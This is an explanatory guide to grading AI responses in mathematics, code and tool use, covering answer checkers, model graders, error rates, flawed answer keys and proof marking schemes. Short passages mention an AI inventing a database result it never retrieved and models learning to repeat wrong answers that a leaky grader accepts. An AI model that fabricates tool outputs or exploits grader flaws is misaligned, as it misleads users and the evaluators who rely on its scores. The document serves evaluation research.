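# Grading mathematics, code and tool use in AI model responses

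## What is graded, and how a verdict can be wrong

Grading an AI model's response means deciding whether the work in it is correct. The work may be a mathematical answer or proof, a computer program, or an account of what a search engine or database returned. Evaluators rarely check all of it by hand. Often a script compares the answer with a key, a set of tests runs the program, or a second language model grades the solution. All of these methods make mistakes, which affect both benchmark scores and the training of new models because the same checking programs are used for both, as Xin points out in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026).

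Suppose a stock manager asks a model to look up the defect rate of the light bulbs in batch 417, calculate the chance that a box of 20 contains at least one defective bulb, and write a Python function for the same calculation with a box of any size. The model sends a tool call (a structured request to outside software, with a function name and arguments), and the stock database returns a rate of 3%. The model then calculates that the probability of no defective bulbs is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.544, so the chance of at least one is about 0.456. Its function returns `1 - (1 - rate)**n`.

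A program can compare the final number, 0.456, with an answer key, but the evaluator must first decide whether "45.6%" and "about 46%" also count. The derivation assumes that bulbs fail independently, and comparing final numbers does not check that assumption. To test the function, the evaluator must choose inputs that would expose a wrong formula. If the model had written `rate * n`, tests with boxes of zero and one bulb would have passed, because the wrong and correct formulas both give 0 and 0.03 there. A test with 20 bulbs would have caught the error, because the wrong formula returns 0.6 instead of 0.456.

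Grading the tool call requires evidence from outside the response, showing which function the model called, with which batch number, and what came back. The grader can then check whether the response reports that result accurately. If the lookup failed and the model made up the 3%, the answer is worthless to the manager even if the arithmetic and the code are flawless.

### The parts of a grading set-up

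The task consists of the manager's request, the database and the criteria for success. The response is what the model returns, and the trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs that led to it. A reference is what the evaluator compares the response with, such as an answer key, a worked solution, a known code change or an expected database. The grader is the program, person or model that issues the verdict, which may be a pass, a fail or a score. Many papers call the grader a "verifier" or a "judge". The harness is the software that runs the model on each task, applies the grader and adds up the results.

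Tasks that change something in the world also have an end state, which is the condition of the files, accounts or database after the model has finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight booking. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task with tools over many steps, can finish with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the evaluator wants to know whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

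Outcome grading judges only the result, such as the final answer, the test results or the end state, while process grading judges the steps. Most widely used benchmarks score outcomes because, according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), outcome scores are simple, objective and comparable across models. The survey objects, however, that a model can reach a correct answer from memory, from a spurious correlation, or through reasoning whose errors happen to cancel. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for graders in mathematics and engineering, includes a set of such responses, with correct final answers but flawed derivations, which an outcome-only grader accepts.

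Process grading can also reject valid work. Anthropic's engineers found that requiring a particular sequence of tool calls made tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. The engineers advise grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. This advice is largely compatible with grading the steps of a proof, because someone who asks for a proof wants the steps, which makes them part of the product. Few users care in which order an agent opened two files. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) treat whether the steps count as a choice to make before measuring error. In their account, if the intended standard includes valid reasoning, a grader that accepts a right answer from flawed steps has made a mistake.

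### Kinds of grader and what they cost

Rule-based comparison needs a short answer and a reference with a definite value. A program extracts the answer from the response, standardizes its notation and tests whether it equals the reference. This takes very little computation. Xin obtained 307,420 verdicts from four such graders on five ordinary computing nodes without graphics processors, with a limit of five seconds per item.

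Running the code requires tests and a working copy of the software that the program runs with. For a short function, that copy may be a bare Python installation. For a repair to a large project, every task needs its own stored environment, with the right versions of the project and its dependencies. Epoch AI, a research group, packaged these environments for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in Python projects. The environments for the 500 tasks in its human-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, took up 30 GiB. One 32-core machine completed the tasks in 62 to 73 minutes, or about eight seconds a task, including the time that the models (of early 2025) spent working on them. Another team had earlier reported more than ten minutes a task on one machine.

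A formal proof needs more preparation, because someone must state the theorem in a proof language such as Lean and write out the proof in full detail. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. Writing the proof accounts for most of the cost, which varies widely. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), AI agents proved theorems about benchmark programs at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each, using specifications supplied by the benchmark. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), which dealt with results from research mathematics, the three runs cost between $189 and $624 in model usage.

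A model grader needs a prompt and usually works better with a reference solution or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid $0.0016 per olympiad proof for a cheap open model and $0.162 for Claude Opus 4.7. On a sample of 200 proofs, the cheap model matched the human experts' pass/fail decisions at least as often as the expensive one. However, each grader was given a correct solution. Grayzel cites a similar study without reference solutions in which cheap graders trailed by about 10% in accuracy.

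Human experts cost the most. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) supplies an automatic grader for olympiad proofs but still bases its main results on expert marks. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Preferences between two business documents can depend on taste, so those figures are weak evidence about mathematics. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges labelled proofs correct or incorrect, justified the label in writing and could abstain. They flagged fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain, though a judge's confidence is weaker evidence than agreement between judges.

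Evaluators often combine these methods. Anthropic recommends using fixed programs wherever they suffice, model graders where the task needs flexibility, and people mainly to validate the other two.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader makes a false acceptance (or false positive) when it marks a wrong response correct, and a false rejection (or false negative) when it marks a correct response wrong. The table sorts 100 hypothetical responses from one model, 60 of them correct.

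| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Response is correct** | 51 | 9 (false rejections) | 60 |
| **Response is wrong** | 4 (false acceptances) | 36 | 40 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 51 of 55, or about 93%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, here 51 of 60, or 85%. The harness would report a score of 55% for a model whose true score is 60%. With five more false acceptances, it would report 60%, even though 18 of the 100 verdicts would be wrong.

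Error rates and precision are easy to confuse, but they use different denominators. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) divides false acceptances by all wrong responses, which gives 4 of 40, or 10%, here, and false rejections by all correct responses, which gives 9 of 60, or 15%. If the same grader, with the same error rates, marks responses from a weaker model that gets 20 of 100 right, it accepts 17 correct responses and 8 wrong ones. Recall is still 85%, but precision drops to 17 of 25, or 68%. Precision therefore depends on the set of responses as well as the grader, and it may not carry over to a harder test.

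Graders differ in which kind of error they make more often. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based graders for mathematics and found precision above 99% but an average recall of 86%, so the graders rejected about one correct answer in seven. Grayzel's three cheap model graders, voting by majority on 1,000 olympiad proofs, had a recall of 91% but a precision of only 74%. Requiring all three to agree cut recall to 78% and raised precision to 86%, which means human experts had still failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

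Filling in such a table takes evidence from both columns. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 150 runs that benchmark graders had marked as failures, so it could find false rejections but not false acceptances. *VerifierBench* (2026) is designed to find both. It tests whether graders reject valid solutions in altered form and whether they accept partial solutions and near misses.

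Sometimes a grader returns no verdict because it crashes or runs out of time. Xin separates these failures from rejections. When given correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms, one rule-based grader returned a verdict on 87.3% of them and was right every time it did. Another returned a verdict on all of its inputs but wrongly rejected 4.8%. The first needs a better parser and the second needs better rules for equivalence, but a harness that records crashes as fails would hide this difference. It would also make a broken grader look accurate on wrong answers, since a program that always crashes would never accept one.

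### What a mechanical check tests

Researchers call mathematics and code verifiable because a machine can often check the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic algebra and proof checkers for mathematics, unit tests for code (small programs that run the code on a chosen input and check the result) and database lookups for facts. The only failure it describes is a model finding an incorrect solution that passes. Huang and colleagues' recall figures show that checks can also reject correct answers.

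Both failures arise because the check tests a stand-in for correctness. Answer checking tests whether a string or value matches the key. A match is strong evidence that the final answer is right, but a mismatch may only reflect unfamiliar notation. With unit tests, a failure is more informative than a pass. A failed test exposes a fault if the test itself is sound, but tests cover finitely many inputs, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes that passing them guarantees nothing about the others. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the general point that many checks test conditions a correct solution must meet, so a pass shows only that the solution meets those conditions.

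A formal proof covers every input, but it proves only the formal statement, which may differ from what the user meant. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Tool-use graders check for an expected end state, and the designer may have overlooked a legitimate alternative. Anthropic reports that on one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the intended solution, but the benchmark marked it as a failure.

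### What verdicts are for

How much an error matters depends on what people do with the verdict. When people compare models, some error is tolerable if it falls evenly across them. The two invented models above earned 60% and 20%, and the grader reported 55% and 25%, which shrank the gap from 40 points to 30 but kept the order the same. Uneven errors are worse. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) excluded four benchmarks after screening for rankings that reflected compliance with an output format instead of ability. This is a risk when the grader requires free text to match the expected answer exactly. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluation organisation METR whose instructions were to reach a stated score, while the grader required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost to models that ignored them. Anthropic also gives a larger example of its own,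 in which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive agent set-up, the score was 95%. It is unclear how much of the rise came from grading alone.

Companies and governments also rely partly on evaluations when they decide about releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The direction of a grading error matters a great deal in these decisions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often assume that a model probably cannot cause harm with a dangerous capability it did not show in testing. A grader that wrongly rejects a working cyberattack would therefore make a dangerous model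 look harmless. By contrast, a buyer who wants to know whether a model can do the accounts should worry more about false acceptance.

In training, the verdict becomes a reward, so the model learns to produce more of whatever the grader accepts. False acceptances are the greater danger when they recur. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) observes that a weak test suite passes the same wrong program every time. The error therefore does not average out like random noise. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on the error rate than on whether the model can find and repeat wrong responses that the grader accepts.

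Verdicts also help to choose among samples: a developer draws many responses to one task and submits one that the grader accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success when the choice among accepted responses is random. Write *a* for the probability that a single sample is both correct and accepted, and *s* for the probability that it is accepted at all. With *N* independent samples on a task,

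success = (*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the grader's precision on that task, and the second is the chance that the grader accepts at least one sample. Take the 100 invented responses as samples for a single task, so that *a* is 0.51 and *s* is 0.55. The success rate is 51% with one sample, 84% with three and 91% with five, but it never exceeds 93%, however many samples are drawn. For the weaker model the limit is 68%. Iyengar shows a similar stall on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, using majority voting instead of a grader. Accuracy stayed near 43% even though at least one sample was correct for 98% of the problems. If a grader never accepted a wrong response, *a* would equal *s* and success would climb towards 100% however many correct responses it rejected. Its false rejections would only mean that the developer needed more samples.

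## Checking a final answer in mathematics

Many mathematics benchmarks ask for a short final answer, which a program compares with an answer key without checking the reasoning. Notation causes most of the difficulty, because the same number or formula can be written in many ways and some notation is ambiguous.

### From response to verdict

A long response may contain dozens of numbers, so the evaluator first sets an answer format. A common instruction is to put the final answer in `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write mathematics. It also helps to word the question carefully. For *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, experts adapted olympiad problems to have short, unambiguous answers. One problem was to find every integer with a certain property, and the answer was "All powers of 2 and all odd numbers". The adapted version is to count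 such integers between 2 and 2,000, and the answer is 1009. The experts also specified degrees for angles and replaced yes/no questions, whose answers a model can guess.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians, requires answers as code rather than free text. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model submits a Python function that returns an object of a stated type, often an integer or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* argues that this approach narrows the range of problems a benchmark can include.

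For ordinary responses, a program must extract the answer. It may look for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", then for the last number. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. Errors also arise when parts of a harness are incompatible. When Xin gave three comparison programs correct answers that were still boxed, the programs accepted 0%, 8% and 75%. Some programs expect the harness to remove the box first, so the low figures are not bugs, but a developer who overlooks this will mark nearly every response wrong.

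Next, the program normalizes the notation. It deletes spaces, dollar signs and a final full stop, removes commas from numbers such as 10,001, and replaces variants of a command with a single form, such as `\dfrac` with `\frac`. Each rule can also delete something that matters. For example, removing commas between digits turns the pair (1,234) into the number 1234.

The grader then parses the cleaned text into a mathematical object, such as a fraction, a polynomial or a set. Before training their own models, He, Liu and colleagues examined five rule-based graders (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, 2025). One grader's parser dropped the exponent from *a*², so the later steps could not distinguish *a*² from *a*. Another grader occasionally stalled.

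A grading program usually starts with the test that takes the least computation, which is to check whether the answer and the reference are identical strings. If they are, the answer passes. If both are numbers, the program checks whether they agree within a tolerance. Otherwise it subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the difference and accepts the answer if the result is zero. This test matches *n*(*n* + 1)/2 with *n*²/2 + *n*/2, although the strings differ. Simplification can run out of time or fail to reduce the difference between equal expressions to zero, so some evaluators also substitute several values of *n* and compare the results.

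The final Skywork grader follows much the same order. It extracts the answer after the reasoning and parses it with Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source library. The answer passes if its parsed form matches the key as a string. Otherwise, the grader uses the library's equivalence test to determine whether it passes. The developers found it crucial to put the key in a box as well, because parsing a bare key could change the expression.

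### Four worked comparisons

Suppose the key is 1/2 and two responses give 0.5 and 50%. String comparison rejects both. A numerical or symbolic test accepts 0.5, because 0.5 − 1/2 = 0. It accepts 50% only if the program divides by 100 when it finds the percent sign. If the program deletes the sign instead, it compares 50 with 1/2 and rejects the answer. But dividing by 100 can also cause an error, because when a question asks for a percentage and the key is 50, it turns a correct "50%" into 0.5. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify's default setting accepted all 20 answers with a percent sign, and its plain-expression setting rejected all 20.

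The text (0,1) may mean the interval of numbers strictly between 0 and 1, or the point with coordinates 0 and 1. If a question asks where *x*² is less than *x*, a model may correctly answer "0 < *x* < 1", but a grader that has parsed the answer key (0,1) as a point will reject it. Loose rules cause false acceptances. A grader that ignores bracket type accepts [0,1] for the interval, which wrongly includes the endpoints, and one that ignores order accepts (1,0) for the point (0,1). The grader needs either the question or a declared answer type to choose the right meaning.

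With √2 as the key and 1.41 as the response, the symbolic test finds a difference of about 0.0042 and rejects. The numerical test depends on the tolerance. Under a relative tolerance *ε*, a response *x* matches a key *k* if

|*x* − *k*| ≤ *ε*|*k*|.

1.41 differs from √2 by about 0.3%, so it passes at a tolerance of 1% and fails at 0.01%. It is correct if the question asked for two decimal places, but not if it asked for the exact value.

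The same formula can accept wrong answers when the key is a large whole number. At a tolerance of 0.01%, a key of 10,000 allows an error of 1, so 10,001 passes. Smaller keys allow an error of less than 1, so an answer that is off by one fails. Xin found this threshold in a SymPy-based program, which rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. This particularly affects counting problems, where off-by-one errors are common.

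### How often rule-based graders err

Huang and colleagues measured grading errors on real responses. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets, collected answers from several models and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the key. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 labels. The table shows each grader's recall on responses from one 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column covers a fifth set, with questions from physics, finance and other subjects.

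| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (mainly string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision stayed at 98% or higher even on the fifth set. The paper's average recall of 86% matches the string matcher's average over the four mathematics sets. The two graders that parse LaTeX average 92% and 93%, so they avoid about half of the string matcher's false rejections. Recall was also lower for stronger responding models, because only those models solved the problems with complicated answers. One wrongly rejected response gave *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24, while the key wrote the same quantity with the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 objects from *n*.

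Xin's audit used equivalent rewrites of 4,990 answer keys instead of model responses. Changes included adding a space or writing a fraction as a decimal. Math-Verify accepted 53.8% of the rewrites in its plain-expression setting and 79.9% in its default setting. The SymPy-based program accepted 87.3%, and a string normalizer accepted 95.2%.

This ranking overstates the string normalizer's performance because Xin scored each program only on the forms it is meant to handle. The normalizer isn't meant to handle sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected all of them. Over the full 31,266 rewrites, it accepted about 87%, roughly the same as the SymPy-based program.

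Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's failures. For example, a correct `\frac{1}{2}` failed when a full stop followed it. Real responses contain these variations in different proportions, so the rates do not predict how many points a model would lose on a benchmark. On the mathematics responses in the table, Math-Verify accepted 88% to 95% of correct answers. But the library's two settings disagreed on half of the rewrites, so the choice of setting matters. Xin and Gupta and Joshi both recommend publishing the grader's name, version and extraction settings with any score.

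In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined only rejected responses. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. A rule-based grader, Prime Verifier, rejected 226,000 of the responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct, and a manual check of 200 found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was natural language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality.

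The 38% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all model responses. If most of the roughly one million responses contained a boxed answer, the grader rejected about a tenth of the correct ones, which is consistent with the recall figures in the table.

### Model graders for short answers

Some equivalences are hard to capture in rules. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the work needed to push a box. The key is 4.9 J and the response is 4.9 N·m, which is the same amount of work. A rule-based grader rejected the response, but a model grader accepted it. The model grader also accepted "4 + 8*t*, 1 + 2*t*, 17 − *t*" for a line whose key wrote *x* =, *y* = and *z* = before the three expressions.

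A typical prompt contains the answer key, the extracted answer, and instructions to judge only whether they are equivalent and to give the verdict in a fixed form. AnswerAutoGrader, the short-answer grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, instead gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the whole solution and the key, and the model extracts the final answer itself. Its prompt includes instructions to ignore the reasoning, to try to prove the two answers equal before calling them different, and to give no partial credit. A solution without a clear final answer fails.

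Human experts had graded 800 of the solutions. AnswerAutoGrader accepted 517 of the 525 correct ones and rejected 274 of the 275 wrong ones, an accuracy of 98.9%. This is strong evidence that it works on olympiad problems adapted to have clear answers, but questions with less clear answers could be harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written some of the solutions, so the model was partly grading its own work.

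Showing the grader the question lets it settle cases such as (0,1), but it can lead a small model to work on the problem instead of comparing the answers. Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompts for models without special training, to keep them from overthinking, and included it for models trained as graders. Their comparison of the two groups therefore reflects the difference in prompts as well as in training.

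They tested both groups on the responses that Math-Verify had not accepted, of which only about one in six was correct. A prompted 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 79% precision and 59% recall. The 1.5-billion-parameter grader that Ma and colleagues had trained reached 90% precision and 86% recall. Its training labels came from a larger model, Gemini 2.0, so it may have learned that model's mistakes.

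A hybrid grader applies the rules first and runs a model only on the answers they reject. This saves computation and keeps the model from making errors on easy cases. On the DeepScaleR problems, a prompted 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model alone accepted only 77% of correct answers, partly because it reasoned too much about simple comparisons. The rule-based Math-Verify accepted 94%, and the two together accepted 97%. On the harder Skywork-OR1 problems, adding Ma and colleagues' trained grader raised recall from 88% to 98% and lowered precision from 98.8% to 98.0%.

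In a hybrid, the model checks only the answers that the rules reject. It can restore correct answers, but it can't fix the mistake if the rules accept 10,001 for 10,000. The model's own false acceptances add to those of the rules, so evaluators need to measure them separately. TinyV is a hybrid of this kind, and Gupta and Joshi note that its developers did not report its false acceptance rate.

Model graders often err towards accepting answers. Gupta and Joshi report that a model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on 500 problems from MATH. A rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones on the same problems. Some model graders accept responses with no content. Other graders err towards rejecting answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a scoring model that accepted 2% of wrong responses but rejected 39% of correct ones, and AnswerAutoGrader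 made few mistakes, most of them rejections of correct answers.

All of these short-answer graders except the scoring model compare an answer with a key. Without a key, a grader must work out the answer itself or find a flaw in the solution. *LiveBench* (2024) tried this on competition mathematics and logic puzzles and found error rates too high to be usable. Models have improved greatly since then, but a grader may still miss errors that a similar model missed when it wrote the solution.

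### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

Comparing a model's answer perfectly with the answer key can still give the wrong verdict if the key is wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Its changelog does not separate wrong keys from faulty questions. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

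Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects, had similar problems. An audit confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. After the revisions, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average. On questions whose wording or answer key had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points.

Wrong answer keys distort scores most when models are nearly perfect. If 5 of 100 keys are wrong and a model answers 98% of questions correctly, it loses about five points to the wrong keys and about two to its own mistakes, so most of its recorded errors come from the keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) manually checked model errors on older, supposedly solved benchmarks and found that mislabelled or badly posed questions caused most of the recorded errors on most of them, and about 90% on several.

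A key can also be incomplete, for instance when it lists only one of two valid solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers and later found that 16.4% of them were correct. These had been marked wrong because the keys were incomplete or the equivalence checks failed.

A question can be flawed even when a model's answer matches the key. Human reviewers of the Skywork training data found questions such as "Which number is greater than 0.7" with the choices missing. Models had still matched the key at least once in 16 attempts. The models may have trained on similar questions, or the answers may have been easy to guess, according to He and colleagues.

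Repair starts with finding suspect items. For the Skywork data, the developers extracted the answer again from each worked solution and kept the problem only if that answer matched the key. This catches copying errors, but not mistakes shared by the solution and the key. Ma and colleagues discarded every question that a model failed in all eight attempts. Their filter removes many broken questions along with some of the hardest valid ones, which is acceptable for training data but not for a benchmark meant to be difficult.

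A model can flag suspect problems in a benchmark, but an expert should work through each one before changing the answer key. The expert can then correct the key, add a missing answer, clarify the question or remove it. Scores under the old and new keys are not comparable, so the maintainers should publish the corrected set as a new version and regrade earlier models, as backlist reports Epoch AI did for a selection of notable models.

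### Choosing a comparison

A benchmark with several kinds of answer needs to label each question with its answer type, so that the harness does not, for example, apply a tolerance meant for measurements to a count.

| Answer type | Suitable comparison | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Integer or count | Exact equality, after removing thousands separators | A relative tolerance accepts near misses |
| Exact fraction or root | Symbolic difference equal to zero | The question does not say whether decimals are allowed |
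| Rounded or measured number | Tolerance based on the precision requested, after converting units | A relative tolerance allows no error when the key is zero |
| Algebraic expression | Symbolic simplification, with numerical substitution as a backup | Different variable names, or formulas that agree only for some values |
| Set of solutions | Element by element, in any order | A missing or extra element |
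| Point, vector or matrix | Entry by entry, in order | The parser reads a point as an interval |
| Interval or inequality | Endpoints, and whether each is included | Normalization removes the difference between brackets |
| Multiple choice or yes/no | Exact match with the label | Correct guesses |
| Words or mixed notation | Rules first, then a model grader with the question and key | The model accepts a near miss |

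## Grading a written derivation or proof

Suppose a model has to find the remainder of 3⁴⁵ on division by 7. It writes:

1. We work modulo 7, so we can replace the exponent 45 with its own remainder on division by 7, which is 3.
2. 3³ = 27.
3. 27 = 3 × 7 + 6, so the remainder is 6.

The answer is right, and a program that compares it with the key will accept it. But the first step is invalid. Because 3⁶ leaves a remainder of 1, the remainders of the powers of 3 repeat every six exponents, and the model should have divided 45 by 6 instead of 7. Both divisions happen to leave a remainder of 3. For 3⁵⁰, the model's method gives 3, but the correct answer is 2.

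How often a correct final answer comes with an invalid proof varies widely between models. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, human judges read the proofs behind correct final answers to problems from MathArena, a benchmark built from recent math competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer scores on the 112 problems. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. These models date from the first half of 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

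Responses also rarely indicate that a proof has failed, so graders have to find the error on their own. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions from the corpus, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

### Grading step by step

A grader can look for errors by splitting the solution into steps and labeling each one. OpenAI's PRM800K, released in 2023, contains about 800,000 such labels for model-written solutions to MATH problems. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and OpenAI used the labels up to the first incorrect step to train a model grader that scores steps.

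ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024, tests graders on the narrower task of finding the earliest error in a solution. Human experts marked that error, if any, in each of 3,400 solutions, and the grader must pick the same step or report that there is no error. The grader's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a grader that never reports an error scores zero. Hard2Verify (2025), from researchers at Salesforce, uses harder material, frontier models' responses to recent open-ended competition problems. Labeling these responses took more than 500 hours of human work, and evaluators can use the labels to test a grader on every step or only on the first error.

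Evaluators who look only for the first error don't have to decide whether later steps that depend on it are also wrong. In the derivation above, step 1 is wrong, and step 2 is true regardless of step 1. The arithmetic in step 3 is correct, but its conclusion depends on step 1. An evaluator who judges each step on its own passes step 3, and one who counts inherited errors fails it. Judging steps on their own helps the writer see what to repair, while counting inherited errors helps the reader see which conclusions to distrust. Annotators need to agree on one convention in advance, or they will disagree about step 3 even though they agree about the mathematics.

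Models often try an approach, abandon it and start again, and the resulting solutions fit neither convention well. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of olympiad problems, instructs its model grader not to deduct points for earlier failed attempts if the final solution is fully correct. The grader must therefore work out which steps the final argument uses.

Omissions are even harder to grade, because there may be no faulty line to label. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a study of university-level proofs, describes a problem about arbitrary graphs in which models assumed the graph was finite so that their induction would end. In another, about the dual of a plane graph, models bypassed the requirement that the graph be connected. A grader finds such gaps by comparing the whole proof with what the problem requires.

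### Marking a whole proof

Mathematics competitions usually mark a proof from 0 to 7, and several recent studies use the same scale. The evaluator uses a reference solution to write a marking scheme for each problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) gives an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with four checkpoints worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points. The scheme caps the score at 5 if the proof of the final lemma is flawed, and it gives no points for merely stating theorems or working through specific examples. A cap prevents a long, incomplete proof from collecting more points than its progress warrants.

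The team used these schemes to build ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs written by three models and marked by experts. The 145 problems came from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. Five experts with national olympiad or comparable university competition experience marked the proofs after a trial phase in which they agreed on how to treat borderline cases. They used each scheme as a guide to the expected solution and gave credit for valid proofs by other methods. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs. Their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and they resolved disagreements by discussion.

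For QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 evaluators with PhD-level training and assigned them problems in the fields they publish in. Where possible, two experts evaluated each problem independently, and a third adjudicated when they disagreed. The experts scored each proof from 0 to 1, justified the score in writing and marked where the errors were. They were to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different approach from the reference. The set has 272 problems and more than 1,300 proofs, and evaluating them took more than 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes a proof.

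The grading interface for *The Open Proof Corpus* hid which model had written each proof. After the first several hundred proofs, it also displayed a list of possible gaps that o4-mini had found, without a verdict. The judges reported that the lists helped them find errors. To check whether the lists were swaying the judges, the team compared the judges' decisions with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change. Agreement did not rise significantly.

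Two judges read about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of that portion. If judges err independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. The real rate could be higher, because both judges may miss an error that is hard to see. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked a mistake, so a second reader would help more than longer instructions.

### A worked example

Suppose the task is to prove that 24 divides *n*³ − *n* for every odd integer *n*. A model writes:

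"Factorize: *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1). One of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3, so 3 divides the product. Since *n* is odd, *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are both even, so 4 divides the product. The product is even, so 2 divides it too, and therefore 8 divides it. As 3 and 8 have no common factor, 24 divides the product."

The error is in the words "and therefore", since 12 is divisible by both 4 and 2 but not by 8. The proof needs the fact that one of any two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4, which makes their product a multiple of 8. A small marking scheme might grade the response as follows.

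| Checkpoint | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Factorizes the expression | 1 | 1 |
| Proves that 3 divides it | 2 | 2 |
| Proves that 8 divides it | 3 | 1, for showing that 4 does |
| Combines the two results correctly | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **7** | **5** |
| Cap if the proof of divisibility by 8 fails | 4 | **Final mark: 4** |

Every statement in the response is true, including the claim that 8 divides the product, so a grader that checks the statements but not how each follows from the last would give 7. Of two careful experts, one might give 6 because a single line repairs the proof, and the other might give 4 because that line is the hardest part of the problem. The cap settles this disagreement in advance. The difference also affects the pass rate, since Wen and colleagues, for example, count 6 or more as correct.

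Another response might show that 8 divides *n*² − 1 by squaring the four possible odd remainders, 1, 3, 5 and 7, and finding that each square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. This argument earns all 3 points for that checkpoint, even though the reference solution does not contain it.

### How well models mark single proofs

The best model graders of 2025 could tell whether a proof was correct about as well as a second human judge. *The Open Proof Corpus* tested models on 292 proofs, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5 matched the human label on 89.3% of the proofs, and on 90.8% by majority vote over five gradings of each proof. Weaker models were of little use. GPT-4.1 matched 61.4% of the labels, less than the 64% a grader would match by rejecting every proof.

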